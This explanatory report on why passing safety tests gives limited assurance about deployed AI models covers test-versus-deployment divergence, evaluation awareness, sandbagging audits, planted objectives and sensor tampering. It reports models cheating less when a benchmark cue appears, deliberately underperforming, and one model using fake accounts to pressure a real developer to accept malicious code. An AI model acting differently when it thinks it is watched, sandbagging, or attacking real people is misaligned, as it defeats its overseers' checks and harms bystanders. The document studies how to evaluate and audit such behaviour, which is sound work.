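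The model's reply can depend on the coin only through the prompt, so the reply cannot carry more than I nats about the coin. Let P be the distribution of the model's behaviour in tests, Q its distribution in deployment, V the total variation distance between them, and M the equal mixture of the two. The information in the reply is the average of two relative entropies, which measure how far P and Q each are from M. By Pinsker's inequality, a relative entropy is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. P and Q are each V/2 from M, so each relative entropy is at least 2(V/2)² = V²/2. Their average is therefore at least V²/2, which gives V²/2 ≤ I, or

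V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.02, the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most 20 percentage points between testing and deployment. A cue that appears in 60 percent of test prompts and 40 percent of deployment prompts carries almost exactly this much information. A model that misbehaves whenever the cue is missing would do so in 40 percent of tests and 60 percent of deployment conversations, a difference close to the maximum. However, a company would almost certainly notice misbehaviour in 40 percent of its tests.

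A tighter bound holds for the more worrying case, a behaviour that never appears in tests. Suppose the behaviour occurs at rate q in deployment. When the fair coin chooses the setting, the behaviour occurs with probability q/2, and anyone who sees it learns that the setting is deployment, gaining ln 2 nats of information. Replies without the behaviour can only add to the average information, I, so (q/2) ln 2 ≤ I, and q is at most about I/0.35.

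| Information in the prompt (nats) | Largest change in any behaviour | Largest deployment rate of a behaviour absent from tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 points | 5.8% |
| 0.002 | 6.3 points | 0.58% |
| 0.0002 | 2 points | 0.058% |

Guaranteeing that such a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in a million deployment conversations requires the mutual information I to be below about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats. A company could train a classifier to separate its test prompts from real ones, and if the classifier did better than chance, its accuracy would give a lower bound on I. If it did no better than chance, the model might still notice a cue that the classifier missed.

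The coin that decides between a test prompt and a real one also has to be fair. If a company has a million real conversations for every test, a prompt drawn from all of them is almost certainly real, so reading it adds very little information about which kind it is, even if every test is labelled as one. Putting that amount of information into the formula would limit the change in the model's behaviour to about half a percentage point, although the behaviour could change completely.

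### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how far off a test's estimate of risk can be when the mix of questions changes in deployment. Suppose a trigger appears in a share e of test questions and a larger share d of deployment questions. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one on questions without the trigger, but its average loss on questions with the trigger is higher by L, on a scale from 0 to 1.

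A trigger can exist without anyone having planted it. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include very little snow, sold to someone who drives only in a snowy region. For the medicines model, the trigger might be kidney disease, which hardly appears in the company's test questions but affects a tenth of the patients at a hospital that adopts the model.

The company draws m test questions at random and uses the replies to estimate the model's average loss in deployment. Whatever method it uses, the expected error is at least

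(dL/4)(1 − e)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the unsafe one. The proof uses the coupling from earlier. The two models can differ on a test question only if it contains the trigger, so their m replies can be made to match with probability at least (1 − e)ᵐ. When they match, the tester can only guess which model it has. The two models' losses in deployment differ by dL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least dL/2, and a guess is on the wrong side half the time.

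With d = 0.1, L = 1, e = 10⁻⁵ and m = 10,000, the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. A small change to the argument doubles it. When the replies match, the tester gives the same estimate for both models, so its two errors add up to at least dL and average at least dL/2. The company could therefore be wrong by an average of 0.045, on a scale from 0 to 1, about a loss that is really either 0 or 0.1.

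If kidney patients had also appeared in a tenth of the test questions, the factor (0.9)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would reduce the bound to practically nothing. With e at 10⁻⁵, the company would need about 300,000 random questions to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such patient. It could avoid needing so many by deliberately adding questions about kidney disease, but only if someone thought to include that topic.

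### Choosing questions and looking inside

An adaptive tester chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. To limit what such a tester can achieve, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a random rule that gives every question the same chance e of being one. Earlier safe answers then give no clue to where the triggers are, and m questions find one with probability at most me. The worst-case error is at least

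(eL/4)(1 − me),

which is only about two in a million with the same numbers.

This bound contains e where the earlier one had d, because the random rule treats all questions alike. On average, a share e of deployment questions are also triggers, whatever patients ask. For triggers to be much more common in deployment, something must connect deployment to the rule. Srivastava proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a secret key can provide this connection, so that every deployment question activates the unsafe behaviour while efficient black-box testers without the key have only a negligible advantage, much as with undetectable backdoors.

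White-box access can help a company estimate the risk if the company has a suitable probe, a program that reads the model's internal computation and detects whether the trigger is active. Suppose a probe correctly identifies 85 percent of triggered questions and 95 percent of the others. Its quality γ is 0.85 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.8. If the probe flags 13 percent of real patients' questions, the company can correct for the probe's errors and calculate the true share of triggered questions as (0.13 − 0.05)/0.8 = 0.10.

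For an error of at most t in the average loss, with a failure probability of at most η, Srivastava gives a sufficient sample size of

18/(γ²t²) × ln(12/η)

from deployment, and the same number from tests. With the probe above, t at 1 percentage point and η at 5 percent, this is about 1.5 million questions from each.

The company therefore needs real deployment questions. It also needs examples where it already knows whether the trigger is active, so that it can measure the probe's accuracy. If it can grade the model's replies to the deployment questions, it doesn't need the probe, because averaging about 18,000 graded replies gives the same precision. A probe is more useful when harm is difficult to grade, for example because it appears months later.

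Srivastava's formula also gives too small a sample size when triggers are rare in tests. The method uses test questions to measure the loss from triggered replies. At e = 10⁻⁵, 1.5 million test questions contain only about 15 triggers, mixed in with some 77,000 false alarms from the probe. That is far too few triggers to measure the loss, so the company would have to find more triggered examples some other way.

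### The problem of induction

These theorems closely resemble the problem of induction. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that past experience cannot prove that the future will resemble it. Any finite set of observations is compatible with some rule that breaks down tomorrow. This alone does not discredit a model's tests, because it applies equally to crash tests and drug trials. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that philosophers of science have long made similar points, and Srivastava says that the worst-case bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers.

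The objection is logically fair, since the premise of hidden divergence comes close to assuming that induction fails. But the theorems are still useful because they identify the assumption needed to apply a test's conclusion to deployment. A drug trial, for example, assumes that a pill acts the same way in the trial as at home. Chemists have good reason to believe this, because a pill cannot detect a trial. Patients can tell that they are in a trial, so researchers give some of them placebos. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated the same kind of assumption about emissions tests, because their software recognised the tests and reduced pollution only during them.

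For an AI model, the assumption is that the prompt reveals little about whether the model is being tested or used, or that the model's behaviour does not depend on what the prompt reveals. The company must also assume that no harmful trigger is much rarer in its tests than in use. These assumptions are about a particular model and a particular set of tests, so evidence can count for or against them. Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when nothing else constrains how the model behaves outside the test.

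### Measuring evaluation awareness

Measurements from late 2026 give companies little reason to take the assumption for granted. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests many leading models before release, summarised recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

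A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, or change its behaviour if it does. It might also consider the question just as often with real users, in which case doing so would not help anyone tell tests from real use. To learn how well the model distinguishes the two, a tester would need to compare the 96 percent rate in tests with the rate in real use.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measure both a model's propensity to distinguish evaluation from deployment and its ability to do so. These can differ because a model that never mentions a test unprompted may still recognise one when asked. They gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research.

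In its system card for Mythos 5.2, the test results published with the model, Anthropic tries to connect the model's awareness of being tested with its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

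cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much these choices differed, or in which direction. A company that knew awareness had reduced harmful replies by 2 percentage points could correct its results. Knowing that awareness affected something in 43 percent of transcripts does not allow any such correction.

Experiments that add or remove a cue are more informative. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding an opening line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7 percent. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and tested the line in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a company's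 tests contained such a cue and its real tasks did not, Fable 5.2 could cheat nearly five times as often in use as in testing.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of what the test was for.

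Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective changed the results substantially, and telling it a false objective changed them substantially in the opposite direction. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. It also means that a failed safety test, like a passed one, may not reflect how the model behaves in deployment.

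### Mistaking real people for simulated ones

In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of cyberattack skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. The model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigators found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment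 even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. A company that dismissed such behaviour as play-acting would be relying on the model to distinguish simulated situations from real ones.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. An improvement due to training should carry over to real use, but much of an improvement due to awareness may not. The test results are compatible with both explanations, which is the situation Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes.

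Reading a model's written reasoning may help less in future, because a transcript that never mentions testing is becoming weaker evidence that the model did not recognise a test. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

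### Replaying real conversations

A company can make its tests more realistic by taking the prompts from deployment. With patients' permission, it could save conversations with the older system, cut each one off just before a reply, and ask the new model to write that reply. *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes "deployment simulation" among OpenAI's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

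Replay can give a strong guarantee for a patient's first message, because there is no earlier conversation to reproduce. If the company also reproduces the instructions and tools the model would have in use, the model receives exactly the same input in both settings, so I is zero for those messages. Even a model that searches every prompt for signs of a test can't distinguish the two settings, and its replies have the same distribution as they would with those patients. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling, so the rule of three applies to first messages like the saved ones.

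Later messages are harder to replay faithfully. The old system wrote the earlier replies in a saved conversation, and the new model may be able to detect that it did not write them. In deployment, it would continue from its own replies, including any mistakes. To test a whole conversation, the company needs someone to play the patient, and an actor or another AI may not write as a worried patient would.

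Deployment also changes over time. New drugs appear, and patients may bring harder questions to a better model. In Srivastava's framework, if the replayed questions are within total variation distance τ of the future ones, using them adds at most τL to the error in the estimated loss. At τ = 0.02 and L = 1, that is 2 percentage points, which may be acceptable for minor mistakes but is far too much for fatal ones.

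A strategic model could also wait for something that no old conversation can contain, such as a reference to next year's news. The company can change the dates and invent news stories, but it has to make them convincing and guess which details the model would check.

To find out whether its tests are realistic enough, the company might build one set of prompts that look like tests and another that look like deployment, then see whether the model treats them differently. Both sets are still tests, though, and a capable model could recognise this and behave well on both. The company could make the two sets easier to tell apart than its real tests are from real use. If the model tried its best to separate them and failed, it would probably fail to tell real tests from real use too. But to rely on this, the company would need to know how hard that second task is, and one cue it overlooked, such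 as the date, could make it easy.

Hsu and Arnesen avoid this difficulty by comparing tests with actual use, and OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between the two. The comparison uses deployment data, so it can be made only after a model is in use, and it covers only the kinds of decision that come up often enough to count.

### Tests of dangerous opportunities

Some differences between test and deployment are deliberate. Suppose the hospital wants the medicines model to place drug orders, and the company wants to know whether it would ever order a lethal dose. A safe test must block orders that a useful deployment would let through to patients. This difference remains however realistic the test looks, and a model that could detect it could behave well whenever its actions had no real effect.

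A difference between the test and deployment matters only if the model can detect it before acting. A company can simulate stock levels, delivery notices and messages from nurses. But it has to prepare in advance for every check the model could make, while the model might need only one simple check, such as ordering a bag of saline and asking a nurse to read out the batch number. The model could also behave well whenever it was unsure and wait for one case where it was confident that the opportunity was real, so it wouldn't have to recognise every real opportunity.

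This argument is strongest for systems much more capable than people. Mythos 5's mistake about its targets suggests that a current model can be badly wrong about which setting it is in. A company could estimate the limits of a model with roughly human abilities by giving skilled people the same prompts and tools, plus extra time, and asking them to identify the real opportunities for harm. If they did no better than chance, the model would probably struggle too, unless it could use cues that people don't notice.

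The hospital could also give the model real authority gradually. At first the model might place only low-risk orders, and a pharmacist would have to approve each one. This narrows the gap between the test and the first day of use, and the hospital can learn from real orders with little danger. However, a year of safe orders under review is weaker evidence about how the model will behave after review ends, because the model can detect that its orders no longer need approval.

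## The same outputs produced for different reasons

Even if the medicines model gave each reply with exactly the same probability as the pharmacists in every possible conversation, it might arrive at its replies in a different way. Where a pharmacist warns a patient out of concern, the model might be repeating a stored answer or working out which reply its trainers would reward.

### A machine that looks up its answers

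Ned Block's paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could hold an hour-long typed conversation on any subject without thinking. The number of possible conversations is finite, because English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining how a particular person would reply. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

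Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, a view he calls psychologism. This view allows intelligent beings to think differently from people. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He would still call them intelligent, because he rules out only certain processes, such as looking up someone else's answers. The philosopher Michael Dummett thought that if a robot behaved as speakers of a language do, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, however different its mechanism.

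The list would be impossibly long. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible. Some AI researchers would also require an intelligent system to avoid this combinatorial explosion, but Block points out that they would then be defining intelligence partly by its internal process. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument on the grounds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence.

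No company can store a list of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so a real AI model that matches the pharmacists in every conversation must compute its replies, but many different processes could produce the same replies.

There would also be little reason to fear a lookup table of the pharmacists' answers, since it has no aims and would give patients the pharmacists' advice. Block's machine shows that matching behaviour does not prove intelligence, which is a different question from whether the behaviour is safe. The perfect actor, an older example that Block takes from Hilary Putnam, is closer to the alignment problem. Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it. We can also imagine people who show every sign of pain without feeling any, and a model might similarly show every sign of concern for patients without having any.

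### When reasons matter

If the model's replies match the pharmacists' on every input it will receive, the results for patients match too. The right dose has the same effect on a patient whether the advice came from kindness, a lookup table or a wish for reward. This is the transfer argument with e = 0, and it doesn't depend on motives. The reasons behind the replies therefore make no difference to patients as long as the model never changes and receives only inputs that the match covers.

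Companies seldom have such a model, so they have to predict how the model they do have will behave on inputs they have not compared. Knowing why it produces its outputs helps them do this. Suppose two shop assistants never steal, one because she is honest and the other because he fears the security camera. They behave identically while the camera works. An employer who wants to predict what each will do when it breaks needs to know why they don't steal.

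Christiano's *returning to arc* (2026) makes a similar point about deceptive alignment. Training would reward a model that behaved well only so that companies would deploy it widely, and might make it smarter without correcting its goal. But a researcher who understood why a model's answers were accurate in training could predict when they would become inaccurate, for example if the model told the truth only while it believed it was in training.

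An experiment on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog shows that the same examples of behaviour can support different reasons for it. Researchers first trained two models on invented documents that explained a model's taste in cheese. One set of documents attributed it to a belief in affordability and the other to pro-American values. The researchers then trained both models on the same examples of cheese preferences, but each model generalised in line with the values in its own documents. In other Anthropic work, one kind of training reduced misbehaviour in the tests it targeted but not in separate automated audits. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others worked more broadly.

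These results do not show that a model reliably acts on the reasons it has read. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that this kind of training generalised inconsistently to principles missing from the later examples. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of those principles from the documents and left only descriptions. The models may have learned partly from examples of good behaviour rather than from the explanations.

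The same issue arises when the model gets new powers. If the hospital lets it order drugs, its prompts will describe ordering tools that no earlier prompt mentioned, and a match on advice is little evidence of how it will use those tools. A model that matched the pharmacists on every possible input would also match them in new surroundings and with new powers, and could depart from them only after someone changed the model itself.

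### The same function after more training

Companies change their models, for example to teach them about new drugs. Training adjusts a network's weights, and two networks with different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to the same training.

A tiny dose calculator shows why. It multiplies a patient's body weight by two stored numbers, a and b. In one version both numbers are 1. In the other, a is 10 and b is 0.1. Both versions give every patient 1 milligram per kilogram, so no test of their outputs can separate them. The company then takes one training step towards 2 milligrams per kilogram. It uses gradient descent, the standard method, which changes each number in proportion to the error and to how strongly the output depends on that number. The output depends on a in proportion to b, and on b in proportion to a. With a step size of 0.1, the results are:

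| Before the step | After the step | New dose per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1.1, b = 1.1 | 1.21 mg |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | a = 10.01, b = 1.1 | 11.01 mg |

The same update has left one calculator giving about nine times the dose of the other.

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general result. They start with a list of forbidden replies and a set of training examples, which may be harmless and unrelated to the list. They call a model robust if it gives none of the forbidden replies now and would give none after a single training step of any size on those examples. They prove that, under mild conditions, a robust network and one that is not robust can compute exactly the same function, and so give the same answer to every question. No black-box test, even with unlimited questions, can therefore certify how a model will behave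 after an update. The theorem puts no upper limit on how much misbehaviour one step could release.

They also built fragile versions of two small language models. One gave safe replies to 95 percent of a set of harmful requests, but to only 9 percent after a single training step on harmless examples. The ordinary version of the same model stayed at about 97 percent. When the step used mathematics problems instead, the fragile version still replied safely 92 percent of the time. A company that retests its model after one update therefore can't assume the result will hold after a different one.

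Bakman and colleagues showed that someone can produce this on purpose, but they do not claim that it commonly happens in ordinary training. They leave open whether milder forms, such as misbehaviour after several harmless updates, arise naturally. Their fragile language models also did not match the robust ones exactly on every input, so thorough enough testing might have found a difference.

*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) reports a related effect in small networks that nobody had sabotaged. Adam, a common training method, keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight and uses it to set the size of later changes. Networks that looked similar on the chosen measurements adapted differently to later training, and altering only this average changed how a network adapted. An auditor who received only the weights would miss the average, because it is stored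 separately. However, the networks were far simpler than a language model, and in one condition a large early difference shrank as training continued.

A company that controls its model's updates can retest the model after each one. If it publishes the weights, or lets hospitals train their own versions, it needs to know how the model would respond to training that the company will never see, and it cannot learn this by questioning the current model.

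### Smiling people and tampered cameras

Access to the weights may not reveal a model's reasons either. Christiano described an AI that predicts what cameras will show if people carry out a given plan. Its users choose a plan for which it predicts smiling faces. It may predict them because people will be happy, or because someone will feed the cameras a false picture. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a diamond that either stays in its vault or only appears to. If faking the picture is easier than achieving the real outcome, a search for plans with good predictions will tend to find plans that fake it. Christiano asked whether an efficient program could always tell which mechanism produced the prediction for a given plan.

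His best example of a hard case comes from arithmetic. Fermat's test for whether n is prime is to pick a smaller number a at random and check whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Primes always pass. For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a. When 2¹⁵ is divided by 15, the remainder is 8 rather than 2. But a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a factor of 561.

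Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the test for different reasons. Suppose someone assumes that every number that passes is prime, and searches for a passing number above 100 that is divisible by 3. No prime above 100 is divisible by 3, so the search will return 561 or another Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that are hard to carry out honestly could return plans that involve tampering.

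Mathematicians can distinguish primes from composite numbers like 561 that pass Fermat's test. When we keep only remainders after dividing by an odd prime, 1 has just two square roots, 1 and −1. With 561 it has others, such as 67, because 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. A better test looks for these extra roots. But nothing in Fermat's test suggests this improvement, and mathematicians found reliable, efficient tests only in the 1970s. Training might similarly find a good predictor of smiling faces without finding any way to separate real ones from fakes.

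Efficient programs might always be able to tell different mechanisms apart. Christiano guessed that there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that some precise version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. It would be surprising if such a law held for all circuits, because it would have consequences for number theory and many other fields. Circuits can also use structure without making it explicit. For example, a primality test can show that a number has factors without revealing them. Christiano knew of no pair of clearly different mechanisms that efficient programs could not tell apart, but he considered this weak evidence for the claim, partly because nobody has defined "different mechanisms" precisely enough to say what would count as a counterexample.

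Christiano argues that an AI can exploit tampering without recognising it, by trying one plan after another until the prediction looks good. The search above finds 561 in the same way, without any concept of a Carmichael number. This answers a possible objection that an AI must recognise tampering to exploit it, so the failure is one of ability rather than alignment.

If some mechanisms are inseparable, interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computation, can't solve the problem, because no efficient method could pick out the fakes. One of Christiano's alternatives is to make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the job is easier than fooling them. Another is to make them hard enough to fool that no plan does it by accident, and then look for signs that the AI is trying to fool them. The first worries him because people would be relying on physical defences against systems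 that would tamper if they could.

ARC researchers have also considered whether tampering is fragile. If a plan fakes two cameras and someone deletes half its steps, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. Half of an honest plan might let a thief take the diamond, but the cameras would usually agree. They might disagree if the honest plan protects the cameras from a thief who is trying to fake the pictures, since half of that plan could leave one camera exposed.

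Obfuscation can hide a trigger from any efficient inspection of a finished model, and it could also hide a mechanism. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, explains that for this reason ARC plans to watch training and record new structures as they form. It adds that nobody has turned the idea of detecting good results produced "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined conjecture, and that this work is mostly on hold. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

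Even a working detector would need the right definition of a normal reason. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano on the problem, described an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. In training the answer is always no, and one day in deployment it is yes. Xu wants assurance that a model uses the same mechanisms in deployment as in training, and in a sense this AI does, because it runs the same check every time and only the result changes. The detector would have to flag the new result as abnormal without also raising an alarm whenever the model encountered an unfamiliar drug.

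Existing detectors use rougher definitions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, for example, measures how much two inputs share a mechanism by how much the model's results on them depend on the same parameters. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that detectors could work well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks they tried.

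### What a look inside would have to show

Two networks can differ internally without differing in anything like aims. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes networks that were trained differently at first and then in the same way. They reached similar accuracy but kept different internal representations. Given enough data, new classifiers trained on either network's representations predicted the correct labels about equally well. Similar internals are not conclusive either, because *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports that the same representations can support different functions in two-layer linear networks.

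To separate two mechanisms, an experiment has to measure something on which they disagree. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how much evidence this takes. They start with a claim about how a network works and consider every mechanism that would make it false. Each trial provides some average amount of evidence against each of these alternatives, measured by relative entropy. Let D be the evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter uses the best mix of measurements. If D is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error rate of α takes at least

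ln(1/α)/D

trials on average. With α at 5 percent and D at 0.1, that is about 30 trials.

They illustrate this with two small networks. In one, four noisy units all receive signals from each other, while in the other, signals travel one way along a chain. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two steps later gets the same results from both, so D is zero. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about 4 trials. If one unit goes unrecorded, however, some questions may stay unanswered no matter how large the sample, and the experimenter may have to intervene on that unit to answer them.

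He and colleagues then examined seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of a few attention heads, components that carry information between words, with outputs from a different prompt, and checked whether the model's answer changed to fit that prompt. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. In one, replacing the outputs of two heads was enough to change the answer to fit the other prompt more than 90 percent of the time, while the other two models required replacing three.

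They also studied five models that refused 65 to 91 percent of harmful requests. Removing one direction, a single pattern in each model's internal activity, cut refusals to at most 1.4 percent. This showed, with only 120 to 200 queries per model, that refusal depended on such a direction, which could not have been learned from refusal rates alone.

To tell a medicines model that simply gives good advice from one that first checks whether anyone is watching, a company would have to work out which internal signals would differ between the two, then record or change those signals. Finding a check for observers inside the model would settle the question, but showing that there is none is much harder because that claim covers every part of the model. He et al. needed about 1,000 interventions to show that no single attention head was enough for a task, and 100,000 to 300,000 to show that no pair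 was. A model with 576 heads has 165,600 pairs and about 32 million sets of three. The prompts were also random samples from ordinary tasks, so a mechanism that responds only to the forty-character string would almost certainly have stayed inactive throughout.

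## How much a pass should raise confidence

A company that cannot prove its medicines model has no hidden check for observers can still ask how much a passed test should reduce its suspicion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the answer. Let M be the claim that the model is misaligned in the dispositional sense, so that its goals would produce unacceptable behaviour in some situations. Then

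Pr[M | pass] = Pr[M] × Pr[pass | M] / Pr[pass].

Pr[M] is the prior, the probability of misalignment before the test, and Pr[pass | M] is the probability that a misaligned model would pass.

Suppose the prior probability of misalignment is 10 percent and aligned models always pass. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are aligned and 100 are misaligned. If 90 percent of the misaligned models pass, they make up 90 of the 990 passes, so a pass lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10 to 9.1 percent. If 10 percent of the misaligned models pass, they make up 10 of the 910 passes, and the probability falls to 1.1 percent.

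| Misaligned models that pass | After a pass, from a 10 percent prior | After a pass, from a 50 percent prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 1.0% |

The size of the test matters only if it changes these pass rates. A test with a million questions leaves the prior unchanged if every misaligned model can recognise it and behave well.

A failed test may not show that a model is misaligned. Suppose there are 900 aligned models and 100 misaligned ones, and that 5 percent of the aligned models fail by bad luck, while 10 percent of the misaligned models fail. Then 45 aligned and 10 misaligned models fail, so a model that fails has only about an 18 percent chance of being misaligned.

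### Passing the same kind of test again

If a misaligned model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each test, about 35 percent of misaligned models would pass ten in a row. Ten passes would then lower a 10 percent prior probability of misalignment to 3.7 percent. If instead 90 percent of misaligned models always pass because they recognise the format of the test, and the rest always fail, the first pass lowers the probability to 9.1 percent. Further passes on tests of the same kind don't lower it any more, because the misaligned models that remain pass them all.

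How much passing a new test should raise confidence depends on how many of the misaligned models that passed the earlier tests would also pass the new one. A different kind of test may catch many more of them. If an inspection of the model's internal activity caught half of the misaligned models that had passed the questions, passing both would lower the probability of misalignment to 4.8 percent.

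A company can also make its own test less informative by training against it. Suppose it retrains every model that fails until the model passes. If the training teaches only what the test rewards, all the misaligned models eventually pass, and a pass is no evidence of alignment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises this problem about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, because outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught the models to game them. A company can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of all its training decisions.

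### Audits of models with planted objectives

To estimate how often misaligned models pass, a tester needs models known to be misaligned. Researchers have deliberately made such models and asked auditors to find out what was wrong with them.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described such an exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They used invented documents to teach a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the automatic graders used in training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and hide this. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about, which suggested it had learned a general aim of pleasing the graders.

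Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the exercise as evidence that access to a model's internals helps auditors. The exercise supports that view, but the teams also differed in their members and methods, and some of the successful ones relied on searching the training data.

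All four teams examined the same model, so their three successes do not show that such audits catch 75 percent of misaligned models. Estimating how often misaligned models pass requires auditing many models with different faults. By the rule of three, auditors would have to catch all of about 30 models with planted faults to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 10 percent would pass, and the estimate would apply only to models like those 30.

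*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous skill. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to work out which ones. The auditors could not reliably separate the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well enough to be indistinguishable from it to the auditors.

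Methods that examined the models' internal activity looked more promising. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A company could still use this training to recover hidden abilities without first identifying the sandbaggers.

Seth and Sankarapu also describe an experiment in which simple probes of a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive replies in realistic tests of concealment, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But if only one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, the probes would raise about 100 false alarms for each deception they caught.

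### Do planted objectives resemble natural ones?

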